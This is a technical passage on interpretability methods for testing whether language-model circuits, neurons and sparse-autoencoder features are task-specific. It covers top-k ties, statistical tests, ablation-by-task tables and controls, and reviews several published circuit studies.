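A top-k list is well defined only if the features on either side of the cut have different scores. Sheng and Fu ranked attention heads by the number of connections each had in the circuit. Many heads tied, and the software ordered tied heads by index. The top-ten lists for the ordinary model and the model with 75% of its weights set to zero had an average Jaccard index of 0.666 on prompts that both models answered correctly. The average fell to 0.028 when the researchers broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores.

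The first figure corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten, and the second to about half a head. If every head had tied, breaking ties by index would have put the same ten heads on both lists and given a perfect score, even though the ranking contained no information.

The low figure may not be the true overlap either, because breaking ties at random can make two tasks look different when their top features are the same. Suppose the same 50 features recur on all 140 prompts in each of two tasks, but each list holds only 30. Breaking ties by index order gives identical lists, while breaking them at random gives 18 shared features on average and a Jaccard index of about 0.43.

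Rankings with finer scores support Sheng and Fu's low figure. In another training run, they ranked the heads once by attribution, with no ties at the cut, and once by the measured effect of changing each head. The index was 0.006 for both rankings, equivalent to one shared head across all nine tasks they tested. They compared models, but ties cause the same problem in comparisons of tasks within one model.

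Recurrence counts are especially prone to ties because they are whole numbers. A researcher can extend each list to include every feature tied at the cutoff, or rank tied features by a finer score, such as average attribution. If neither is practical, the researcher can break ties at random many times and report the range of results.

### Features that fill every list

Some features appear on almost every list because they are active on almost every input. Feldhus and colleagues looked at the transcoder features in Gemma-3-12B that were most active just before the model gave its rating. In both the grammar and the similarity task, most of these features were active on every prompt and seemed to signal that the next token would be a number. One of them responds to the first digit of numbers in ordinary text.

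Features like these can dominate a comparison. If the same 20 appear on two lists of 30, and the other ten on each list are different, the Jaccard index is 20/40, or 0.5. Without those 20, it is zero. They can also push a more selective feature off the list, which makes a task seem to have no features of its own.

Parts with unusually large outputs cause a similar problem. Pandey found that first-layer attention heads in Gemma-3-27B had outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, so they dominated the rankings for both tasks. The lists shared eight of 15 heads, about 70 times the chance level. But the top heads changed their output in almost unrelated directions for the two tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06. Pandey excluded the model from that part of the analysis. Dividing each head's score by the typical score in its layer would be another option.

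For features that are almost always present, a simple correction is to subtract a baseline rate:

$$\text{adjusted rate}_i = r_i(\text{task}) - r_i(\text{baseline})$$

Here $r_i$ is feature $i$'s presence rate. A feature with a rate of 0.98 on the task and 0.97 on the baseline gets an adjusted rate of 0.01, while one with rates of 0.60 and 0.05 gets 0.55 and now ranks well above it.

The baseline determines which features the correction removes. Subtracting the rate on ordinary web text would remove features that are active everywhere, but it would probably leave those that are active when a number is about to appear. Subtracting the rate on prompts that call for a number but not a judgement would remove both kinds.

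Baseline subtraction can also create false overlap. If a feature's measured baseline rate is too low by chance, using that rate for both tasks raises the feature's score in both. Measuring the baseline on a separate sample for each task avoids this. A feature that is always present but three times as strong on one task still gets an adjusted rate of zero. Comparing average activation or attribution as well can reveal this difference.

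### Testing the difference directly

Even with these corrections, finding a feature in one top-k list but not the other doesn't test whether its scores differ, because the lists don't show how far apart the two scores are or how uncertain each one is.

Feldhus and colleagues report a feature in layer 47 that is among the top features for ungrammatical sentences but not for grammatical ones. They suggest it carries a signal for low ratings. They also describe it as more active on ungrammatical sentences, which is better evidence than its absence from the grammatical list. How specific the feature is depends on how much more active it is on ungrammatical sentences.

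The direct test compares the feature's scores in both tasks, including the task whose list leaves it out. For presence rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, measured on $n_A$ and $n_B$ prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$p_A-p_B \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

Suppose a feature appears in 36 of 60 graphs for one task and 27 of 60 for another. A consensus threshold of 50% would put it in the first task's circuit only. The difference in rates is 0.15, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no difference. With the same rates in 1,000 graphs per task, the interval would be 0.11 to 0.19. The difference would then be clear, but the feature would still appear in 45% of the second task's graphs and would hardly be specific to the first.

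Attributions need a slightly different test:

1. Calculate the feature's attribution on every prompt in both tasks, before pruning, and count it as zero only where the feature is inactive.
2. Divide each attribution by the prompt's total absolute attribution, because scores for different outputs may be on different scales.
3. Find the difference between the two tasks' averages.
4. Shuffle the task labels among the prompts many times, recalculating the difference each time.
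5. Calculate the p-value as the share of differences at least as large as the real one in either direction, counting the real one among them.

If the prompts come in matched pairs, such as the same stored memory with two different new facts, the shuffling should swap labels only within pairs. This removes variation the two prompts share and usually makes the test more sensitive.

### Correcting for many features

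Testing every feature will produce false positives. With 2,100 features and a threshold of 0.05, about 105 would pass even if none differed between the tasks. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000024. A permutation test would then require at least 42,000 shuffles, because with 10,000 the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001 and no feature could pass.

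The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It accepts some false positives but limits their expected share among the features that pass. To keep that share below 5%, a researcher ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)}\le \frac{0.05\,r}{m}$$

Every feature up to that rank passes. If 100 of the 2,100 features pass, about five of them are likely to be false positives. Pandey tested whether changing the shared heads affected sycophancy, using three methods on six models, and 14 of the 18 tests passed this correction.

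The correction must cover every feature the researcher considered, not just those that looked interesting. A researcher who chooses one feature on one sample and tests only that feature on a second sample needs no correction.

A significant difference shows that a feature's score is higher in one task, but a selectivity claim also requires the score in the other task to be close to zero. A researcher can decide in advance what counts as close enough, such as a presence rate below 5%, and check that the whole confidence interval falls below it. A feature that appears in none of 60 graphs barely meets that standard, because the 95% upper limit on its true rate is 4.9%. If it appears in even one of the 60, the limit rises to almost 8%, and the researcher would need to test more prompts to support the claim.

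## Removing features and measuring every task

A feature's activation and attribution scores can differ sharply between tasks without showing that the model needs the feature for any of them. To test whether the model needs a set of features, researchers remove the set and measure what the model can no longer do. If removing the set lowers accuracy on deletion prompts from 95% to 35%, and removing random features barely changes it, the model needs that set for deletions.

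But the same features might also be necessary for translation and arithmetic, perhaps because they help the model follow instructions of any kind. To find out, the researcher has to measure the model's performance on those tasks with the features removed.

### The ablation-by-task table

The results of the full experiment form a table with a row for each set of features removed and a column for each task measured. The numbers in the table below are invented. They give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by a model that starts at 95% on all three tasks. The last row is a matched control.

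| Features removed | Deletion | Translation | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion set | 60 | 4 | 42 |
| Translation set | 46 | 50 | 70 |
| Sums set | 4 | 4 | 46 |
| Random features | 2 | 2 | 40 |

Li and Subramani summarise tables like this with a specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researcher removes task $B$'s features, and let $n$ be the number of tasks:

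$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

The formula compares numbers within a column, because the task is fixed and only the removed features vary. The gap is 60 − (46 + 4)/2 = 35 for deletion, 46 for translation and −10 for sums.

Translation has the largest gap because it depends on its own features much more than on the other two sets. But removing its features damages every task, and the gap doesn't measure the damage to deletion or sums.

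Comparing numbers within a row answers that question, but it can mislead when a task is easily disrupted. Removing the sums set lowers the score on sums by 46 points and on each of the other tasks by only 4. That difference of 42 points is the largest of the three sets, but removing random features also lowers the sums score by 40 points. Almost any disturbance harms performance on sums, and removing the sums set does little more damage than removing random features.

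Subtracting the random row from every other row corrects for this:

| Features removed | Extra damage to own task | Mean extra damage to other tasks | Difference | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion set | 58 | 2 | 56 | 35 |
| Translation set | 48 | 37 | 11 | 46 |
| Sums set | 6 | 2 | 4 | −10 |

Only the deletion set does well on both measures. The correction doesn't change the specificity gap, because it subtracts the same number from every set in a column.

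Both measures are averages, so they can hide an exception. If removing a set of features lowers the score on one of ten other tasks by 50 points and doesn't affect the rest, the mean drop is only 5 points, which is a good reason to publish the whole table. Ablation can also have little effect on a task because the model already performs near chance. In one of Li and Subramani's experiments, the model scored 51% on true-or-false logic problems, about the same as guessing, so ablation could hardly lower its accuracy.

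Removing parts that appear in only one task's circuit can still damage other tasks, so the other columns still need to be measured. Li and Subramani tested this with attention heads and MLP blocks. For each pair of tasks, they separated the parts that the two circuits share from those in only one, and ablated each group. For five of their six tasks, ablating the exclusive parts damaged other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive parts were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25%.

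Their consensus threshold may partly explain this. A part counted as belonging to a task only if it appeared in the circuit for every prompt, so a part that also appeared in 99% of another task's circuits would still count as exclusive to the first task.

### Damage in both directions

Suppose removing one set of features harms deletion but not translation. The set might be selective for deletion, or deletion might be easier to disrupt than translation. If removing a second set harms translation but not deletion, a difference in how easily the tasks are disrupted can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries.

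In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four domains. For each task, they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution, then measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks with those neurons disabled, which gave 2,070 combinations. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when the domains differed.

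| Domain the neurons came from | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing the language neurons caused the models to make grammatical errors, but they mostly reasoned as before. When the physical-reasoning neurons were removed instead, the models reached wrong conclusions, though their sentences were still well formed.

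This is strong evidence that the domains depend on different neurons, but it counts against the neurons being specific to single tasks. The neurons that matter for one language task also matter for others, so "language" describes them better than "subject–verb agreement".

A double dissociation between two tasks also doesn't show whether a third task needs either set of features, or prove that the model performs the two tasks in different ways. In the box experiments by Rai and colleagues, the circuit for questions about the first box did poorly on questions about the eighth. Removing each circuit in turn might well produce a double dissociation between two versions of the same task.

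The size of the damage is also hard to compare when tasks are scored on different scales. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares how much removing parts of a model harms its reading and its writing. It measures the severity of each removal by how far the model's next-token probabilities move overall, which favours neither ability. Even so, the paper withdraws two of its summary statistics. The first depended on the scales chosen for the two scores, and the second was explained by a term that both scores contain.

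### What to put in the feature's place

Zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head or a neuron, which may never be zero in normal use. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes that removing part of a model can create internal states unlike any that occurred in training. The damage may then come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the part.

The problem is smaller for SAE features because most of them are zero on most tokens. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) chose zero ablation for this reason in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*.

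The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Suppose a feature's activation is about 8 on deletion prompts and zero on translation prompts. Setting it to the deletion average during translation would switch it on, and any damage would make a selective feature look general. Averaging over each task's own prompts avoids this, but then the feature stays at about 8 on deletion prompts and the ablation removes almost nothing. Zero ablation is therefore a sensible default for SAE features, with mean ablation as a check.

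Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation, though some of their numbers differed. For circuits made of neurons, the average specificity gap under one attribution method was 29.4 points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE doesn't reproduce the model's activity exactly. In the SAEs that Li and Subramani used for Gemma-2-2B, the unexplained share of the variation ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. A researcher who replaces the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, also removes everything the SAE missed.

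Adding the error back solves this. It is equivalent to subtracting only the ablated features from the original activity:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features to remove, and $f_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$, as before. If $S$ is empty, the model behaves exactly as the original does. Another fair method is to use the reconstruction in both runs, one with the feature and one without it.

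A drawback of keeping the SAE's error is that it may still carry information about the task. If removing a "deletion" feature has little effect, the model may be relying on the part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture.

### Matching the controls

Li and Subramani express the damage relative to a matched control:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random parts}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

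A control set of features needs to match the tested set in more than size. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so removing a random sample may change nothing, and almost any active set would then look important by comparison. Li and Subramani drew their control features only from those with a nonzero attribution score on at least one prompt used to find the circuit. A stricter control also matches how often and how strongly the features are active.

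A full table needs a separate control for each column. Random features that are as active as the deletion set on deletion prompts may be inactive on translation prompts, in which case removing them would not measure how fragile translation is.

### One feature or a set

Removing a whole set of features shows whether the set matters, but not which features in it do. A set of ten can look general because one feature is general, or look specific to one task because its one general feature has too small an effect to notice.

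To make a claim about a single feature, such as feature 159,920 from the memory study, a researcher would remove it alone and measure every task. It would also help to remove its whole set, restore only that feature, and measure how much accuracy returns. The first test can miss a feature that has substitutes, while the second can miss one that works only in combination with others.

### Backup parts

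Substitute features can hide the damage from removing a feature on any task, so the researcher has to check for them on every task. Suppose that removing a supposed deletion feature lowers the translation score by 2 points, and removing only its likely substitutes lowers it by 5. If removing the feature and the substitutes together lowers the score by 45 points, translation can use the feature after all. The evidence is the additional loss of 45 − 2 − 5 = 38 points when both are removed.

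It helps to record the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy. If removing the feature lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the correct answer is still the model's first choice, so accuracy stays the same even though the feature contributes.

### Nine features and a word-label task

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied features that help a model work with whatever the prompt contains. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on four tasks:

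- **Literal Sequence Copying:** find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of words and repeat the word that followed it.
- **Word Content:** learn from the prompt which label goes with which trigger words, then label a new list containing one of the sets of triggers.
- **PrOntoQA:** apply a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
- **Token Translation:** translate a word after seeing examples.

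Each task had 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, drawn from 1,000 families of prompts that shared a template or set of examples. To qualify, a feature had to be active at the final token on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts within at least 90% of the families. Between 4 and 78 features qualified, depending on the task and the SAE.

This rule requires high sensitivity but not high precision, so a feature active at the end of every prompt would qualify for all four tasks.

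The researchers then removed all of each task's features at once, keeping the reconstruction error, and compared the results with those for 20 control sets matched on activation frequency and strength. The table shows the results for one type of SAE, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Accuracy starts at 100% because the test used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

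| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Mean accuracy without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Token Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Across all three SAEs, removing the chosen features did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 comparisons, with drops of 4.3 to 82.1 points. This is convincing evidence that the model relies on these sets, although the controls may not fully match the chosen features in how often they are active. The rule selects nearly every feature that is active on 90% of a task's prompts, so if the researchers measured frequency on those prompts, most controls must have been active less often.

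Hoang and colleagues measured each feature set only on its own task. They describe its contribution as "specific", but they compared it with the contribution of random features, not with the set's effect on other tasks.

The overlap between the feature sets suggests that at least some of the sets are not selective. The highest Jaccard index is 0.40, between the five Literal Sequence Copying features and the nine Word Content features in the TopK SAE, which means the two sets share four features. Removing all five copying features cut copying accuracy by about a third, so removing the Word Content set, which includes four of them, would probably reduce it too.

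A feature that belongs to only one set isn't necessarily selective either, since it may have just missed the threshold for another.

Selecting features that recur across prompts can also favour those that represent the prompt's format. Li and Subramani found 256 SAE features that each appeared in the circuits for at least half of their IOI prompts, where the model has to pick the right name. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing the highest-ranked features for each individual prompt instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared features represent the template, and that the features that determine the name vary from prompt to prompt.

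The features in Hoang and colleagues' sets clearly affect the answers, but they might do so by handling a format that several tasks share. Testing every set on all four tasks, and on a fifth with a different layout, would help settle this.

### Two families of features chosen by different rules

Hoang and colleagues also report that none of these features is among those selected for a factual task, naming a city's country. They caution that this applies only to the selected features, not to the whole dictionary. The way they selected the two families may explain much of the separation.

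They chose the factual features with a mask trained to select a small set of features that can be copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, so that the model names Japan as Paris's country but still gets other facts, such as its language, right. Copying a feature that is equally active for every city changes nothing, so including it in the mask doesn't help. The recurrence rule, by contrast, selects features that are active almost regardless of the prompt's content.

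The two rules could therefore produce separate lists even for the same task. The lack of overlap is also probably not due to chance. In the ReLU SAE, the factual list contains 12,900 of about 65,000 features, so if the 78 PrOntoQA features were a random sample of the dictionary, about 15 of them would be on it. Applying both rules to both kinds of task would show how much of the separation comes from the rules and how much from the tasks.

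### Features that detect and execute a task

Kharlapenko and colleagues did test features on other tasks. They gave Gemma-1 2B, an earlier model in the same family, prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the model has to infer the task from examples. Their 23 tasks include finding opposites, translating words and naming capitals.

They found two kinds of features. Task-execution features are active mostly on the arrows, just before the model answers. Task-detection features are active almost entirely on the answers in the examples, where the task has just been completed.

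To find the execution features, the researchers averaged the model's activity on the arrows across many prompts for a task. Adding this average to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. They then searched for a small combination of SAE features that had the same effect.

One experiment added each execution feature to prompts for every task and measured how much the model's predictions improved. Most features helped only one task. The main exceptions were in groups of similar tasks, such as translation, where several tasks shared a general feature and needed another to specify the language. Detection features showed a similar pattern.

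The main chart makes the execution features look more selective than the raw results do. The researchers counted any harm to a task as no effect, rescaled the results for each task, and set small values to zero. A feature that helped one task and harmed all the others would therefore appear perfectly selective. They also published an unfiltered version, which shows many features with weaker and less specific effects.

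Adding a feature tests whether it can bring about a task, but not whether the model needs it for that task. When the researchers subtracted execution features from prompts with examples, the effects were much less specific. But they subtracted a fixed amount, which changes the model's activity on every prompt and so could harm tasks that never use the feature. Ablation would leave a prompt unaffected if the feature were inactive on it.

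In another experiment, removing a task's main detection feature substantially reduced the activation of its main execution feature, with attention patterns held fixed. The effect was particularly strong between translation tasks. It was unusually weak between the detection and execution features of two tasks, naming a person's profession and changing a verb to its "-ing" form.

The closest experiment to a full ablation-by-task table used whole circuits. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the most important features until the model kept only 30% of its original performance, measured relative to a model with every candidate feature removed. They then measured performance on all the other tasks. The damage was mostly limited to the targeted task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks. Performance on a fragile task would have dropped whichever circuit they removed,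 so fragility is unlikely to explain the result.

This is good evidence that the circuits are selective, but only in the second half of the network. The researchers left out the earlier layers partly because those layers mostly process individual tokens, and features there may well serve many tasks. Doing this much damage also required removing several hundred features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature is selective. The researchers often found several competing features for the same task, which could hide the effect of removing just one. To test whether single features are selective, one could remove each task's main execution feature, alone and then with its competitors, and measure the effect on all 23 tasks.

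## How the answer depends on the unit studied

Whether a circuit looks selective also depends on what its parts are. Researchers can trace the same behaviour through whole attention heads and MLP blocks, through single neurons, or through SAE features. Li and Subramani compared these units on the same tasks. The heads and blocks recurred from prompt to prompt but mattered about equally to every task, while the neurons and SAE features were more selective but rarely recurred.

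### The same tasks with large and small parts

The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI and three multiple-choice tests. Of these tests, CopyColors has questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, while ARC Easy and ARC Challenge have school science questions. The five models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

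For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution. The consensus threshold was 50%.

They calculated attribution in two ways. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) compares each prompt $x$ with a corrupted version $x'$ that has a different answer:

$$\hat e_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

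Here $a_c$ is the output of part $c$, $L$ is the log probability of the correct answer, and $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts' token vectors. The formula averages the gradient at $m=5$ points along the path from the corrupted prompt to the original.

The averaging helps detect redundant parts that a single gradient at the original prompt would miss, such as two parts whose sum is capped at 1. If each part rises steadily from 0 to 1 along this path, their sum is below the cap at three of the five points, so EAP-IG gives each part a score of magnitude 0.6.

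Relevance patching (RelP) also multiplies an activation difference by a gradient, but it calculates the gradient with modified rules. Among other changes, it treats attention patterns as fixed, as attribution graphs do.

In the table, necessity is again the damage relative to a random control, and the specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
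|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Removing a task's EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks did almost no more damage to that task than removing another task's circuit. Removing a neuron circuit did much more damage to its own task, but neuron circuits covered only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit.

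### How much of the model each circuit removes

Part of this contrast comes from how many large parts a model has. Gemma-2-2B has 234, of which 208 are attention heads and 26 are MLP blocks. A tenth of the total is about 24, and nearly all the parts EAP-IG selects at that size are MLP blocks. The consensus circuit for addition has 24 MLP blocks and no heads.

Circuits this large have to overlap. If two tasks each drew 22 of the 26 blocks at random, their circuits would have a Jaccard index of about 0.73. The values for pairs of tasks in the two Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00. Removing 24 of 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, which would push the specificity gap towards zero. A control can't match such a circuit in size, because only two MLP blocks are left outside it.

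The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, RelP circuits contain at most about half of the MLP blocks, and their specificity gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuits usually contain more than half of the blocks, and the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Five models are too few to establish the pattern, but these results suggest that circuits made of large parts can be somewhat selective when they leave enough of the model intact.

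Removing a neuron circuit takes out much less of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the average neuron circuit contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, or about 1%. A comparison of the two units therefore also compares removing most of a model's MLP blocks with removing a small fraction of its neurons. Larger neuron circuits were less selective too. When the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons per prompt instead of the top 10%, the gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 points to 18.1.

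### SAE features behave like neurons

One might expect SAE features to combine the advantages of both units, since each is supposed to represent one concept that many prompts share. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs on the model's activations after each of its 26 layers. When they removed features, they kept the SAEs' reconstruction error in place.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | SAE features |
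|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average size of a consensus circuit | About 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse | 91–100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Features were about as selective as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the difference in consistency came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. It was 29% for CopyColors, 22% for IOI, and between 2% and 5% for the other three tasks. When the researchers required a feature to appear on 75% of prompts, reuse was at most 8.4% on any task.

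Feature circuits had a tenth as many parts as neuron circuits and did about as much damage, but the difference in size came largely from the selection rule. Only features whose activation differed between the original and corrupted prompts received a score. There were 10,700 to 31,100 of these per prompt, and the feature lists took the top 10% of them. The neuron lists took 10% of all neurons in the model.

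Removing a circuit also does a lot of damage to other tasks, even with a gap of 28%. When their own feature circuits were removed, addition lost all of its accuracy and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs. These four tasks still lost 26% to 31% on average when another task's circuit was removed. The circuits are therefore selective only in that each of these tasks depends most on its own.

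Larger dictionaries tend to split features into narrower ones, so the researchers repeated the reuse and necessity measurements with SAEs four times as wide, but only for the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed about the same for CopyColors and IOI and fell slightly for addition. The whole analysis covers one model and no transcoders, so it is only indirect evidence about circuits like those in the memory study.

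### When a small gap has another cause

IOI is the clearest exception to the neuron results. Removing the IOI neuron circuit didn't change accuracy on IOI, so the circuit showed no specificity. Like the recurring SAE features for IOI, the recurring neurons may represent only the sentence template. A specificity gap near zero can therefore mean that the recurring parts are used for every task, or that the parts used for the task don't recur and so were left out of the circuit.

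Among the large parts, only addition had exclusive parts that mattered mainly to that task. On every other task, Li and Subramani did the most damage by removing the parts shared by two circuits. For logic, IOI and CopyColors, the exclusive parts mattered little even to their own task. The researchers suggest that such parts are either noise from the attribution method or useful only in combination with others.

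The corrupted prompts may explain some of these differences. For addition, the corrupted prompt is a different sum, so the comparison counts any part of the model that processes the numbers. For the three multiple-choice tasks, it is the same question with the answers in a different order, so a part that recalls the relevant science but behaves the same way in any order isn't counted. The "science" circuits therefore mostly describe how a model finds the letter of the right answer, which may be why they resemble the CopyColors circuit under RelP, with a Jaccard index of 0.46 to 0.86.

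### Two methods can disagree more than two tasks

The choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For large parts, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If a researcher traced addition with one method and logic with the other, the low overlap would be weak evidence that the tasks differ.

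A difference in circuit size can't explain the disagreement. In Gemma-2-2B, the addition circuit has about 24 parts under EAP-IG and 18 under RelP. If the smaller circuit were entirely inside the larger one, the index would be 0.75.

The methods tend to select different kinds of parts. EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks in the Gemma models and draws more from early layers. The average rank correlation between the methods' underlying scores is also only 0.36. The correlation is higher in the Llama models, at 0.39 to 0.61, but the circuits there still overlap by only 0.15 to 0.45.

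For large parts, the necessity results favour EAP-IG, because removing its circuits did far more damage than removing their controls. For neurons, the results don't show which method is better. The two methods' neuron circuits had an average index of only 0.16, yet removing either did about the same amount of damage. Each method may find a different portion of what the task needs, or the model may contain substitutes that neither list includes in full. In either case, a neuron's absence from one method's circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it for the task.

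Resampling the prompts gives a noise floor, which shows how much a circuit varies when the method stays the same. A claim that should hold whatever the method therefore also needs testing with a second method. Some findings here hold under both methods. For example, neuron circuits were more selective than circuits of large parts under both, even though the two methods did not pick the same parts for the circuits.

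### Overlap as a shared algorithm

Several earlier studies treated overlap between tasks as a finding in itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

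In both tasks, some attention heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy the answer from the prompt. Between these steps, "inhibition" heads in IOI steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects other heads direct them to the object the question is about. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both.

The researchers then tested whether the shared heads work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts correctly, and its inhibition heads were active but not focused on the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers forced attention to the wrong colours in three inhibition heads and in one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

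The rise alone is not strong evidence, because the intervention used knowledge of which colours were wrong. Changing only the head that directly lowers scores raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. After the researchers redirected the inhibition heads, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that the same connection between heads works in both tasks.

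Merullo and colleagues also checked that high overlap isn't inevitable. Only 22% of the Greater-Than circuit was in the Colored Objects circuit, and 17% was in the IOI circuit. For the circuit that names a country's capital, the figure was 25% for both. But these percentages count MLP blocks, which the main comparison left out. If only heads are counted, the Colored Objects circuit shares four of the nine in the Greater-Than circuit and four of the seven in the capitals circuit. The shared heads mostly detect repetition or copy information, so they may be useful for many tasks.

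Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more closely related tasks, in which GPT-2 Small had to continue sequences of digits, number words or months. They distinguish two reasons why tasks might share parts of a network: the tasks need the same operation, or the network has more features than neurons. To show that the first reason applied, they examined what the shared attention heads do.

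One head linked months that were in order but not digits that were out of order, which suggests that it detects sequences. Another attended mainly to the latest item. Removing either of these heads lowered the score on every task by at least 28%. In Llama-2-7B, removing the heads for continuing sequences made the model fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 20% to 33% when random heads were removed.

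Lan and colleagues infer that arithmetic uses the same circuits. The random controls make general damage a less likely explanation, but they may differ from the removed heads in how active they are. Testing a task with no numbers or sequences would also have been useful.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) compared circuits for ten string operations, such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last characters. They measured how much the circuits overlapped and how well each performed on related operations. By combining two circuits, for example by taking all the parts of both, they could account for behaviour that neither explained alone. This is stronger evidence than overlap because it tests what the combined parts can do.

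### Overlap as machinery that every task needs

Li and Subramani reply that these studies don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the shared parts are necessary for almost everything the model does. In their own results, even the circuits for addition and science questions overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

This is more than would be expected by chance, given the sizes of the circuits. The model has 28 MLP blocks, and each of the six circuits contains between about 16 and 28 of them. Random selections of those sizes would have about three blocks in common.

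The other three shared parts are attention heads. At the last token, one head puts 76% of its attention on the start-of-text marker, a common pattern in heads that are doing little. Another puts 74% on the body of the prompt and concentrates on what the task requires, such as digits in sums and names in IOI. The third splits its attention between the marker and the body. The researchers describe these roles as general-purpose. They did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do.

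The reply is most convincing for MLP blocks, because each contains thousands of neurons that can serve different tasks. It applies less directly to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, because that figure counts only attention heads. A shared head could still serve two tasks in different ways, but the intervention on the inhibition heads is evidence that these heads interact in the same way in both tasks.

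A model can also use similar operations for two tasks whose top-ten lists of heads don't overlap. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Merullo and colleagues found that the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten most important for Colored Objects had none in common, but at least five of the ten IOI heads played the same role in Colored Objects.

### What would separate the two readings

The two explanations make different predictions:

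| Test | If the tasks share an algorithm | If every task needs the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared parts and measure tasks that don't need the algorithm | About as much damage as removing matched random parts | Much more damage than removing random parts |
| Copy the parts' activity from one task's prompt into the other's | The intermediate result carries over | The answer stays the same or becomes unrelated |
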